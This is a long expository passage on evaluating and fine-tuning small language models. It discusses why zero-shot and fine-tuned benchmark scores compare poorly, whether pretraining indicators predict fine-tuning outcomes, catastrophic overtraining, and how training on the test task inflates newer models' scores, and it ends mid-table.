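Many papers on fine-tuning methods use a collection called Commonsense170K. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Adapters*, built it from the training sets of the eight tests in the LLaMA table, about 170,000 questions in all. They trained one model on the whole collection for three passes and then tested it on each dataset. Since Touvron and colleagues had published zero-shot scores for LLaMA-7B on the same eight tests, it is tempting to put the two sets of scores side by side:

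| Dataset | Training questions | LLaMA-7B, zero-shot | LLaMA-7B, LoRA | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 9,400 | 76.5 | 68.9 | −7.6 |
| PIQA | 16,100 | 79.8 | 80.7 | +0.9 |
| SIQA | 33,400 | 48.9 | 77.4 | +28.5 |
| HellaSwag | 39,900 | 76.1 | 78.1 | +2.0 |
| WinoGrande | 63,200 | 70.1 | 78.8 | +8.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,300 | 72.8 | 77.8 | +5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,100 | 47.6 | 61.3 | +13.7 |
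| OpenBookQA | 5,000 | 57.2 | 74.8 | +17.6 |
| Average | | 66.1 | 74.7 | +8.6 |

LLaMA-7B scores lower on BoolQ after LoRA training on it (68.9%) than it does zero-shot, but the two scores measure different tasks. In the zero-shot test, the model sees the Wikipedia paragraph that goes with each question. The LoRA prompt, which Hu and colleagues print in their appendix, leaves out the paragraph and asks for true or false, so the model has to answer from memory. The 68.9% is better compared with the 64.5% that BERT reached when Clark, Lee and colleagues trained it on the questions alone.

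The other rows also mix two kinds of test. Touvron and colleagues scored the answer texts in the cloze formulation, using the per-character rule for most datasets and mutual information for BoolQ and OpenBookQA. Hu and colleagues listed the options in the prompt and trained the model to name one, for example "ending3". On SIQA, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 52.3% zero-shot, only 3.4 points more than the 7-billion-parameter version. Because a model nine times the size gained so little, the cloze format probably lowered both scores, and much of the 28.5-point rise may come from the change of format.

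A valid comparison would test the untuned LLaMA-7B with Hu and colleagues' prompts, but their table doesn't include that test. It does show that scores depend heavily on the training method, so "fine-tuned on Commonsense170K" is no more precise a description than "zero-shot". With three alternatives to LoRA that also train a small number of added parameters, LLaMA-7B scored 42.1%, 67.9% and 69.8% on HellaSwag, all below its zero-shot cloze score of 76.1%. In *BeamLoRA* (2025), LLaMA 2 7B scored 62.2% after training with ReLoRA, 83.6% with ordinary LoRA and 89.1% with DoRA.

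Comparisons within the BoolQ column of Hu and colleagues' table are also unreliable because of the missing paragraph. They copied the scores for GPT-3 (60.5%) and PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model (88.0%), from the LLaMA paper, where both models had the paragraph. They tested ChatGPT themselves with prompts matching their own templates, so it presumably scored its 73.1% without the paragraph.

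Papers still use the suite, and their descriptions don't always resolve the problem. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) describes BoolQ as questions paired with passages, but credits its prompt templates to Hu and colleagues, among others. Scoring methods also differ. *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning* (2026) scores seven of the tests by having a program search the model's written output for the answer, and scores BoolQ by comparing log-probabilities.

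### When a small tuned model "beats" a large one

Sood and Savelka point out that their fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B exceeds the published scores of GPT-3 and PaLM on HellaSwag and PIQA. It scored 90.8% on HellaSwag, compared with zero-shot scores of 78.9% for GPT-3 and 83.4% for PaLM. Hu and colleagues similarly report that a tuned LLaMA-13B averaged 81.5% on the eight tests, compared with 77.0% for ChatGPT, but they note that the smaller model had trained on the training sets of all eight.

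These results are real, but fine-tuned small models reached similar scores before GPT-3 existed. In 2019 a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 77.1% on PIQA, and the fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a larger model, scores 77.8%. The Qwen3 score looks remarkable for such a small model only when compared with GPT-3's zero-shot 81.0% rather than with RoBERTa's score. The large models in these comparisons were also not fine-tuned on the training questions. When Qwen3-8B was, it beat Qwen3-1.7B on all five benchmarks.

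The unequal comparison can still be the relevant one for someone who has labelled data and only one task. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) studies relation extraction, which means finding statements in a text such as that one person is another's sibling. It compares five fine-tuned open models, with 360 million to 3 billion parameters, against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got only a minimal prompt. The measure is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses relations or reports false ones. On general texts, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.66, while a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 0.83.

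An organization that needs exactly these relations, and has labelled examples of them, could run the small model on a single consumer graphics card and keep its documents private. But Christou and Tsoumakas state that the result doesn't mean small models are intrinsically stronger. A version of RoBERTa they trained on the task also beat both frontier models, so they credit the training. Each relation dataset has its own list of relations and rules for when each applies. A tuned model learns these from the examples, while a minimal prompt to a frontier model leaves much of this out. A longer prompt with definitions and examples might close some of the gap.

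Fine-tuning seems to help more when the labels follow special rules. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports that most large models, without examples, matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like model at recognizing sentiment, which needs little explanation, but most scored lower than it at sorting texts by genre and topic, where the labels follow detailed guidelines. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), the best zero-shot systems scored on average only about a point below models fine-tuned on the same kind of data, though there were large differences in both directions on individual test sets.

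The amount of labelled data matters too. *Small or Large?* (Gondara, Sayle and colleagues, 2025) compared three small models of 108 to 345 million parameters with an untuned 12-billion-parameter Mistral model at sorting cancer pathology reports. With 40,000 training reports, every tuned small model scored at least 0.95 on F1, against 0.76 for Mistral. On a harder task with 1,000 reports, two of the three scored 0.60 and 0.61, below Mistral's 0.65. The third, which had been pretrained on a large collection of clinical text, scored 0.78. The abstract nevertheless states that the tuned small models consistently outperformed the large one.

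None of these wins shows that the small model is better in general, because that would require tests on tasks it hadn't trained for. In arithmetic, Hu and colleagues tested LLaMA-13B with LoRA on MultiArith, AddSub and SingleEq, three sets of word problems that they present as unlike the training data. It beat the much larger GPT-3.5 on all three, but their training sources include MAWPS, a repository that draws on those sets. On GSM8K, a harder set whose training questions they also used, GPT-3.5 led by 56.4% to 47.5%.

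*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers a different task, in which models grade other models' answers. When the only available training data came from another domain, using a large model without fine-tuning worked better than fine-tuning on that data. Christou and Tsoumakas tested their specialized models only on the kind of text they had trained them on, and make no claim about other kinds. A company that fine-tuned such a model on news articles would have to label some contracts to find out whether it also worked on contracts.

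## Does the model with the better zero-shot score stay ahead after fine-tuning?

In Sood and Savelka's tests, fine-tuning changed the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, but the largest stayed ahead on every benchmark. That is an easy case, because the models are from the same family and one has 13 times as many parameters. Developers often have to choose between models of about the same size. Fine-tuning every candidate is expensive, so they would like to rely on the zero-shot scores they already have.

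### Fifty versions of one model

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested how well that works at a fixed size in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* They started from one model with 1 billion parameters and trained 50 variants of it, each on a further 100 billion tokens. The variants differed in their training objective, their learning rate (the size of each update to the weights), their mix of sources such as web pages and code, and how their documents were filtered and labelled.

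The researchers then fine-tuned each variant separately on the training questions of BoolQ, PIQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and OpenBookQA, and averaged its five test scores. They did the same for two other kinds of task: answering questions using a retrieved document, and answering factual questions from memory.

The 50 variants form 1,225 pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the variant that looked better on an indicator before fine-tuning also had the better average afterwards. The indicator's accuracy is the share of pairs where this was true, and random guessing would score 50%.

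| Indicator before fine-tuning | Five commonsense tasks | Questions with a document | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33.2% | 38.0% | 35.4% |
| Perplexity on masked stretches of text | 70.3% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| One-shot accuracy on the commonsense tasks | 57.3% | 56.9% | 52.5% |
| Five-shot accuracy on questions with a document | 69.6% | 76.6% | 70.4% |
| Five-shot accuracy on questions from memory | 43.7% | 44.7% | 46.7% |

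On the commonsense tasks, the variant with the higher one-shot accuracy (measured with one solved example in the prompt) also scored higher after fine-tuning in only 57% of pairs. Accuracy on a different task, answering questions from a retrieved document, correctly predicted which variant would win on the commonsense tasks in 70% of pairs.

One reason is that most variants were nearly tied at the start. In the data that Zeng and colleagues published, 43 of the 50 have one-shot averages between 60% and 62.3%, and chance alone could easily produce differences of half a point. But large differences could mislead too, as three of the variants show:

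| Variant | Ordinary perplexity | One-shot average | Fine-tuned average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to predict the next token, lowest learning rate | 2.5 | 62% | 70% |
| Trained to fill in masked text, highest learning rate | 3.3 | 56% | 75% |
| Trained to predict the next token, about a quarter of its data code | 2.7 | 52% | 70% |

In zero-shot evaluation, the second variant scored about five points below the first, and the third scored ten points below the first. After fine-tuning, the second scored about five points above the first and had the highest average of all 50, while the third matched the first.

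A confusing prompt may also have distorted the one-shot scores. The sample prompt in the paper's appendix shows BoolQ questions without their paragraphs, and one example is answered "True" while another is answered "No". If the actual prompts looked like this, the scores partly measured how well a variant performed on a confusing prompt. In the published data, two pairs of variants also have identical values on all five indicators. If this is a copying error, it could affect up to 97 of the 1,225 comparisons.

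### Why lower perplexity pointed to the weaker model

The variant with the worse ordinary perplexity usually did better after fine-tuning. Perplexity correctly predicted the better variant only a third of the time, while random guessing would be right about half the time.

The training objectives explain much of this. Some variants were trained on next-token prediction, which is what ordinary perplexity measures, and others on span corruption, in which the model fills in short stretches of hidden text. The span-corruption variants were trained less on predicting the next token, so their perplexity was worse. But they tended to do better after fine-tuning, in line with earlier findings about this objective.

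The learning rate had a similar effect. Among the variants trained only on span corruption, increasing the learning rate from 0.00025 to 0.001 worsened perplexity from 2.6 to 3.3 but raised the fine-tuned average from 70% to 75%.

Perplexity also depends on the text used to measure it, in this case the Pile, which includes scientific papers, code and books as well as web pages. Six variants had the same next-token objective and learning rate but different mixes of data. The one trained only on web pages from Common Crawl had the worst perplexity of the six but the second-best fine-tuned average. The variant with the lower perplexity scored higher after fine-tuning in 5 of the 15 pairs. The six fine-tuned averages were within about 1.5 points of one another, though, so this group is weak evidence by itself.

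Nearly all the small open models in published tables were trained to predict the next token, so the 33% figure doesn't apply to a comparison of Llama 3.2 1B with OLMo-1B, for example. Choosing the model with the worse perplexity isn't justified either, because the relationship could disappear or reverse with another set of variants.

The better indicators became more reliable as the gap between the fine-tuned models widened. Zeng and colleagues sorted the pairs into fifths by the difference between their fine-tuned averages. Five-shot accuracy on questions with a document correctly predicted the better model about half the time in the closest fifth and about 90% of the time in the fifth with the widest gaps. But a developer learns the size of the gap only by fine-tuning both models, and so can't know beforehand how reliable the prediction is for a given pair.

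A classifier trained on all five indicators did somewhat better, at 75% for the commonsense tasks. The researchers trained it on pairs drawn from 30 variants and tested it on pairs from the other 20. They still needed a shortlist of seven or eight to be sure of including the best variant. Indicators this accurate can help a developer drop weak candidates, but the developer still has to fine-tune the last few to choose between them.

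### More pretraining, worse results after tuning

Models of the same size can also differ in how much text they were trained on. More text normally improves zero-shot scores, and developers now train small models for far longer than they once did. But Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a case where the extra training made the fine-tuned model worse, which they report in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*.

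OLMo-1B's developers released checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, from throughout its training. The researchers fine-tuned these checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. They chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged three runs. This fine-tuning teaches a model to follow instructions and uses none of the benchmarks' training questions, so the benchmark scores afterwards measure how much of the base model's ability survived.

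As a base model, OLMo-1B kept improving up to 3 trillion pretraining tokens. After instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did worse than the 2.3-trillion one, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of responses to instructions, and by about 2% on benchmarks such as ARC. It performed at the level of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Ranking these checkpoints by zero-shot score would have put them in the wrong order for anyone planning this kind of tuning.

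Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. It didn't affect every measure. When they trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images, scores on the image task kept rising with more pretraining, while PIQA scores after tuning fell.

Their explanation is progressive sensitivity: the longer a model has trained, the more damage a change of a given size does to it. They tested this on models with 15 to 90 million parameters, trained from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. In the first experiment, they added random noise to the finished weights:

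new weights = old weights + γ × random noise

The noise added to each weight was proportional to the spread of its initial values, and γ set the overall strength. For a fixed γ, the noise raised perplexity more in models pretrained on more tokens, while the perplexity of the undamaged model kept falling. Perplexity after the noise is the sum of these two trends, and it is U-shaped. It falls at first because the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, then rises once the added damage exceeds the improvement. With stronger noise, the rise starts after fewer tokens.

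A simplified mathematical model shows how this can happen. Consider a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Let σₙ be the strength of the nth feature, d the width of the network and γ² the variance of the noise added to each weight. Learning the nth feature then changes the expected loss of the noisy network by at least

(2dγ² − σₙ) × σₙ

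The σₙ² term is the decrease in loss from learning the feature, and the 2dγ²σₙ term is the increase in loss because noise can now disturb that feature too. Once the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², each new one the model learns increases the loss. Language models are not linear networks, so this shows only that the effect is possible in principle.

Replacing the noise with real fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers fine-tuned a 30-million-parameter model on mathematics, code, question answering and several classification tasks. At a fixed learning rate, the more pretraining the model had received, the more fine-tuning damaged its general text prediction. A lower learning rate reduced the damage but could prevent the model from learning the new task well.

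When they chose the learning rate that worked best on each new task, the effect remained in some cases. With more pretraining, general text prediction eventually got worse after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks they plotted. Performance on the new task itself got worse for two of them, RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) and TREC (sorting questions by type). So the problem can involve more than forgetting old skills, but it is far from universal.

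The same experiments found no catastrophic overtraining in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model up to 3 trillion tokens. That may be because larger models avoid the problem, or because this one hadn't trained long enough. At 3 trillion tokens, it had trained on about 430 tokens per parameter, while overtraining in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500. Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. If the onset of overtraining depends on this ratio, which nobody has established, the 7-billion-parameter test stopped much too early to show that larger models are safe.

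### Is the learning rate to blame?

The OLMo-1B comparison has another weakness, which Springer and colleagues acknowledge. The checkpoints came from one training run with a declining learning rate, so the 3-trillion-token checkpoint had both trained on more tokens and finished at a lower learning rate than the 2.3-trillion-token one. To remove this difference in their own small-scale experiments, the researchers lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

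In a follow-up, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that the declining learning rate is the main cause. They fine-tuned four models with 1 billion parameters (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on the Anthropic-HH conversations, and all four lost some of their general ability. Among runs that had learned the conversations equally well, those with higher fine-tuning rates had lost more of this ability and changed the model's internal representations more.

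Their explanation relies on sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upward when the weights move away from their current values. Suppose there is only one weight x and the loss is λx²/2, where λ is the sharpness. With learning rate η, a step of gradient descent replaces x with

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

This brings x closer to the minimum only if ηλ is below 2. Training at learning rate η therefore can't settle where the sharpness is above 2/η. When developers lower η towards the end of pretraining, sharper regions become stable and the model can move into them. Fine-tuning then disturbs the model more, because a step of the same size raises the loss more in a sharper region.

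Rofin and colleagues note that no definitive proof shows language models follow this pattern, since their training is more complicated than plain gradient descent. But they cite several studies in which lowering the learning rate led to sharper models, and work by Watts and colleagues (2026) in which controlling sharpness during pretraining reduced forgetting.

The final learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because all the small runs by Springer and colleagues ended at a learning rate of zero and the longer ones were still more sensitive. But longer runs do spend more steps at low learning rates, so the two accounts may be compatible. Either way, someone who tunes a heavily trained small model should try a low learning rate first and rerun the general benchmarks afterwards.

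### Starting lower and finishing higher

The amount of fine-tuning also matters. *No Second Run* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) measures how fast different base models improve with more fine-tuning. The paper describes the training of 801-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. This model is larger than the small models in most of these studies, but the method works at any size.

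The researchers fine-tune each base model on the same data for one kind of task, test it at several points along the way, and fit a line to the scores:

score after N steps = b + k × log₁₀(N ÷ N₀)

N₀ is the number of steps at the first test, b is the fitted score at that point, and k is the number of points gained each time the amount of fine-tuning grows tenfold. The number of steps needed to reach a target score s is then

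N₀ × 10^((s − b) ÷ k)

They use "learning aptitude" to mean a model's ability to learn from added data, and judge it from b and k together. If one model has b = 30 and k = 10, and another has b = 40 and k = 5, the first catches up after a hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data, when both reach 50. The second is the better choice for a developer with only a few examples.

The paper reports this comparison for 801-30B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly, and SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether it can solve real programming problems.

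| Test | Model | First score | Gain per tenfold increase | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 801-30B-A3B | 31.3 | 8.6 | 48.7 |
| BFCL | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 40.0 | 3.3 | 46.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 801-30B-A3B | 27.0 | 9.2 | 43.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0 | 5.0 | 8.8 |

On BFCL, 801-30B-A3B started almost nine points behind at step 55, had taken the lead by step 697 and finished 2.4 points ahead at step 3,485. On SWE-bench Pro, it led throughout. The paper therefore has one example of a model starting lower and finishing higher, and the developer of 801-30B-A3B chose the two models compared.

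A straight line also describes the scores only roughly. If both models had followed their fitted slopes from their first BFCL scores, their scores would have crossed at around step 2,450, but they actually crossed before step 697. On SWE-bench Pro, Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed at zero for its first three tests, which doesn't fit a straight line well either. Extending such lines beyond the measured range would be risky.

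A steep slope also does not necessarily mean that a model is a better learner in general. The pretraining data of 801-30B-A3B included more than 100 billion tokens of recorded attempts by AI agents to solve programming tasks. Some of its apparently fast learning could be fine-tuning drawing out skills it already had.

Cai and colleagues also compared checkpoints from a single model's pretraining, which removes differences between developers. They gave 23 checkpoints a short, standard round of fine-tuning and calculated the correlation between the rankings before and after, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. For the 13 earlier checkpoints, whose base scores spanned 2.7 points, the correlation was 0.80, though the checkpoint ranked sixth before fine-tuning came first afterward. For the 10 later ones, whose base scores spanned only 1.2 points, it was 0.44.

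During one stretch of almost 3 trillion training tokens, the average base score stayed near 61 while the fine-tuned score rose from 65.3 to 66.8. A developer looking only at base scores might have stopped the run. The researchers didn't repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds, and they used different benchmarks before and after fine-tuning, so score changes between individual checkpoints may be noise, but the rise over the whole stretch is more convincing.

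### Taking the best score over several protocols

A base score can also stay flat because the test no longer elicits what the model knows. To guard against this, Cai and colleagues use what they call max-over-protocols evaluation. They test each checkpoint by comparing the likelihoods it assigns to the possible answers, by having it write answers without examples, and by having it write answers after a few examples. They keep the highest score for each benchmark.

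On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the protocol that gave the highest score changed during pretraining. A curve from one protocol would have mixed the model's growing ability with its changing response to the format. Taking the highest score across protocols reduces that problem, much as the better-of-two rule in OLMES does.

Like that rule, it inflates scores somewhat, which matters most when some models get more attempts than others. Cai and colleagues compared base models using one default setup for every model except Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which they found unusually sensitive to the prompt. For that model they took the best of several configurations on each benchmark, and it still came last.

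### A practical task

Most companies that fine-tune a small model do so for their own task rather than for a benchmark such as HellaSwag. In *How Small Can You Go?*, Huang, Drietomský and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters on a task at Mastercard, extracting merchant details from card transactions. Given "SQ* WAL-MART #1234", for instance, a model should identify "SQ*" as the payment intermediary and the rest as the merchant's name. The model must output ten such fields in JSON, a structured text format.

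The researchers fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 6,125 transactions and tested it on 1,213 others. They used a long prompt with an output template and a shorter one without a template. Most or all of the models had already had instruction training. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Zero-shot, long prompt | Zero-shot, short prompt | Fine-tuned, long prompt | Fine-tuned, short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
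| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.580 | 0.698 | 0.968 | 0.966 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.654 | 0.758 | 0.962 | 0.966 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.591 | 0.621 | 0.962 | 0.954 |
| Aya 3.35B | 0.384 | 0.366 | 0.957 | 0.952 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.487 | 0.551 | 0.951 | 0.946 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.025 | 0.271 | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.257 | 0.096 | 0.939 | 0.929 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.874 | 0.855 |

Zero-shot order predicted fine-tuned order quite well here. Using each model's better prompt, 26 of the 28 pairs among the eight models kept their order after fine-tuning. With the long prompt alone, 23 did. But the number of parameters predicted the order just as well. Excluding the one pair of equal size, the two 4-billion-parameter models, the larger model scored higher after fine-tuning in 26 of 27 pairs.

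The size of a zero-shot lead was much less informative than its direction. Qwen 3.5 2B led Aya by 0.17 before fine-tuning and trailed it by 0.006 afterwards. Qwen 3.5 0.8B scored 0.025 with one prompt and 0.271 with the other, but 0.946 with both after fine-tuning. Some models failed before fine-tuning largely because of the output format. For example, Gemma 3 270M never produced valid JSON with the long prompt.

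Differences of a few thousandths between the fine-tuned models are too small to trust. Huang and colleagues saved up to 12 checkpoints per run and reported the one with the best test score, which makes the scores slightly too high and can change the order of models with similar scores. They also deployed the seven smaller models on a commercial serving platform, where Aya's score fell by 0.03 to 0.05 and the others' fell by about 0.01 at most. Qwen 3.5 2B scored higher than Aya there, as it had in the zero-shot test. The researchers suspect a software compatibility problem but didn't find the cause.

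### When zero-shot order is a fair guide

Models from different developers can also keep their order if their starting scores are far enough apart. Cai and colleagues gave six base models with 26 to 35 billion parameters the same fine-tuning on mathematics, science, code and instruction following. The second and third columns below each show an average over 13 benchmarks, some of which appear in both sets. The last column shows an average over five harder tests of long documents, factual knowledge and learning from the prompt.

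| Model | Base model, general tests | Fine-tuned, general tests | Fine-tuned, specialized tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 76.7 | 83.8 | 20.5 |
| 801-30B-A3B | 73.1 | 81.3 | 28.7 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B | 73.1 | 79.9 | 10.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 68.5 | 78.8 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.2 | 78.3 | 11.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 55.7 | 63.5 | 10.7 |

The models kept the same order on the general tests after fine-tuning, although most of the gaps shrank. On the specialized tests, the third-placed base model came last. So a base score is a better guide when the later task resembles the tests that produced it. Six models are a small sample, but another study ranked 61 models before and after fine-tuning.

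Zero-shot order is most reliable when the models differ greatly in size, or when they have similar sizes and training but their scores are far apart under a protocol both can follow. It is unreliable when the scores are within a point or two of each other, when the models had different training objectives, or when one of them can't follow the format. No fixed number of points guarantees that a lead will last after fine-tuning. A five-point lead didn't last among the 1-billion-parameter variants with different objectives, and even a lead of 17 F1 points didn't last between Qwen 3.5 2B and Aya in the local test.

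When it is unclear which model will do better after fine-tuning, it is often practical to fine-tune the two or three leading candidates if they are this small. The 23 training runs by Huang and colleagues took about 462 hours on a single desktop workstation, or roughly 20 hours each.

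## Why do newer base models score higher for the same training compute?

In developers' comparisons, a new small model usually scores higher than older ones, often because it had more training. But newer base models also tend to score higher than older ones trained with the same amount of compute, and there are three possible reasons.

One explanation is better general training, where improved data or methods make the model better at most tasks, including tasks nobody tests. Another is contamination, where the training data contains test items, so the model can recall answers instead of working them out. The third is training on the test task, a term Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Here, developers use their knowledge of the kind of test when they train the model, but not the test items themselves.

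Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give several examples from technical reports. The developers of Qwen 1.5, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo mixed instruction data, which pairs requests with good answers, into the pretraining text. Stability AI rewrote some of the pretraining data for StableLM 2 to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 by comparing the benchmark scores of trial models. All of these count as base models, although some were trained on many questions with answers.

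Even a choice among ordinary web pages can have a large effect. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study by Apple researchers, tests an existing filter called DCLM-Baseline, which keeps pages that resemble instruction data or explanations from a Reddit forum. The filter's creators chose those two kinds of text by testing candidates against benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens of unfiltered pages scored 27.4% on MMLU, close to chance. Trained on filtered pages instead, it scored 52.8%, but its HellaSwag score rose by only 0.9 points.

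Rewritten text gave a similar result. Nemotron-CC, a web collection from NVIDIA, includes synthetic versions of its pages, some written as questions and answers. A model trained only on the real pages scored 28.8% on MMLU, while one trained only on the synthetic pages scored 55.4%. HellaSwag scores hardly changed. The models may have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions with lettered answers, but they may also have learned more facts, since ARC-Easy scores rose by 5 to 7 points in both comparisons.

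### Fifty-six models before and after the same training

To find out how much training on the test task matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models at November 2023, because technical reports began to mention such practices around then. They estimated each model's training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens and fitted this equation:

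A = α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

A is the model's accuracy and C is its training compute. r is the accuracy of random guessing, and cₑ is the point on the log scale at which models start to do better than random guessing. α is the rate at which accuracy rises beyond that point. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute. ε is random noise.

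Models trained with the same compute can differ in size. OLMo-1B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, took about as much computation as Pythia-6.9B, trained on 300 billion. Pythia-1B took only about a seventh as much. If OLMo-1B beats Pythia-1B, part of the reason may be that it had more training, and θ excludes that part of the difference.

The estimate of θ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, with three passes through it. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 training questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. Afterwards, the newer and older models differed by half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

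Older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, and many of them rose from chance level. Newer models gained little, as one would expect if they had already had similar training. On MMLU, the fine-tuning changed a model's rank by 4.8 places on average, and by 16 in one case.

The result held when the researchers moved the dividing date to September 2023 or January 2024. It also held when they tried five learning rates for each newer model and kept the best, while leaving the older models at their original settings. The release date itself probably isn't what matters, because splitting the models by language instead gave a similar pattern. Models trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU, and this lead vanished too.

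### Recreating the lead in older models

If newer models lead because they trained on the test task, older models given that training should gain a lead over those without it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues copied each older model that had at least as much training compute as the smallest newer one. They fine-tuned the copies for one pass over the same task data and left the originals unchanged.

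The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than newer models outscore older ones. This makes sense because every copy had the extra training, while some newer models may have had little. When the researchers fine-tuned both groups further on the task data, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each test.

They also trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones using only compute and accuracy. It was right 74% of the time for GSM8K, where guessing would give 50%, but only 53% of the time when they replaced the older models with fine-tuned copies. The classifier had so few models to learn from that its failure is weak evidence that the groups are alike. The experiment with the copies is more convincing, because the researchers chose which models to fine-tune.

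This experiment shows that training on the test task can produce a lead of the observed size. Better data could in principle produce a similar lead, so the experiment doesn't establish how the newer models got theirs. The results for ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag help to distinguish between these explanations.

### ARC and HellaSwag with and without letters

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested all 56 models on ARC-Challenge, with 25 solved examples, and HellaSwag, with 10, both in the usual cloze formulation. Then they retested the models with the options listed by letter, as in MMLU. They also did the reverse for MMLU by removing the letters. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in points, at equal compute. An asterisk means that the gap was not statistically significant.

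| Test | Cloze | Letters | Letters, after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1* | 12.0 | 1.4* |
| HellaSwag | 1.2* | 11.4 | 0.9* |
| MMLU | 0.8* | 6.8 | 0.5* |

The first two columns cover the same questions and models, but newer models lead only when they have to answer by letter. If they knew more science or had better common sense for their compute, they should also lead in the cloze formulation. Memorized test items would probably have raised their cloze scores too.

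Cloze scores alone could hide a real difference between strong models because they level off, as Gu and colleagues found on ARC-Challenge. The lettered test in the last column does separate strong models, and the newer models' lead is missing there too once every model has trained on the format.

The formulation therefore matters even more than usual when a table compares small models of different ages. An older small model may score near chance when answering by letter only because it never learned the format. Fine-tuning older models on 64,000 examples lowered the training compute at which MMLU scores began to exceed chance from roughly that of Pythia-6.9B to that of Pythia-410M. A 12-point lead on lettered ARC-Challenge over a model that never learned the format is no evidence of better science knowledge. Cloze tables like the one in the LLaMA paper have much less of this problem.

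Newer models show no lead in the cloze column on average, but an individual model's cloze score could still be inflated. Older and newer models could also have benefited equally from contaminated data. Besides giving a model practice with letters, a developer can train for a test by choosing pretraining text on the same subjects and in the same style.

Newer models kept some of their lead on other tests. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, the lead fell from 3.6 points to 2.4 after fine-tuning. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics, it fell from 1.6 to 1.3. Both leads remained statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning data didn't match these tests well enough. The MATH problems contain much more LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, than their mathematics examples did, and most of their multiple-choice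 training questions had only four options. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. This supports their explanation for MMLU-Pro, but some general improvement may remain, especially in mathematics.

### Pretraining text that resembles the benchmarks

The Apple researchers tested directly what happens when a developer picks pretraining text to suit the benchmarks. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking or BETR, works like this:

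1. A program converts the benchmarks' training questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into lists of numbers that represent their content.
2. Each benchmark question ranks the documents by similarity to itself, and a document's score is the best rank it gets from any question.
3. A simple classifier learns to recognize the top 10% of documents in the sample.
4. The researchers apply the classifier to the whole collection and keep the highest-scoring documents, up to 10% of all tokens.

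They used this method to target either ten common benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA, or 39 others, including BoolQ. The table shows the scores of 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from one web collection. The ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA tests were zero-shot.

| Documents used | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average of the ten | Average of the 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
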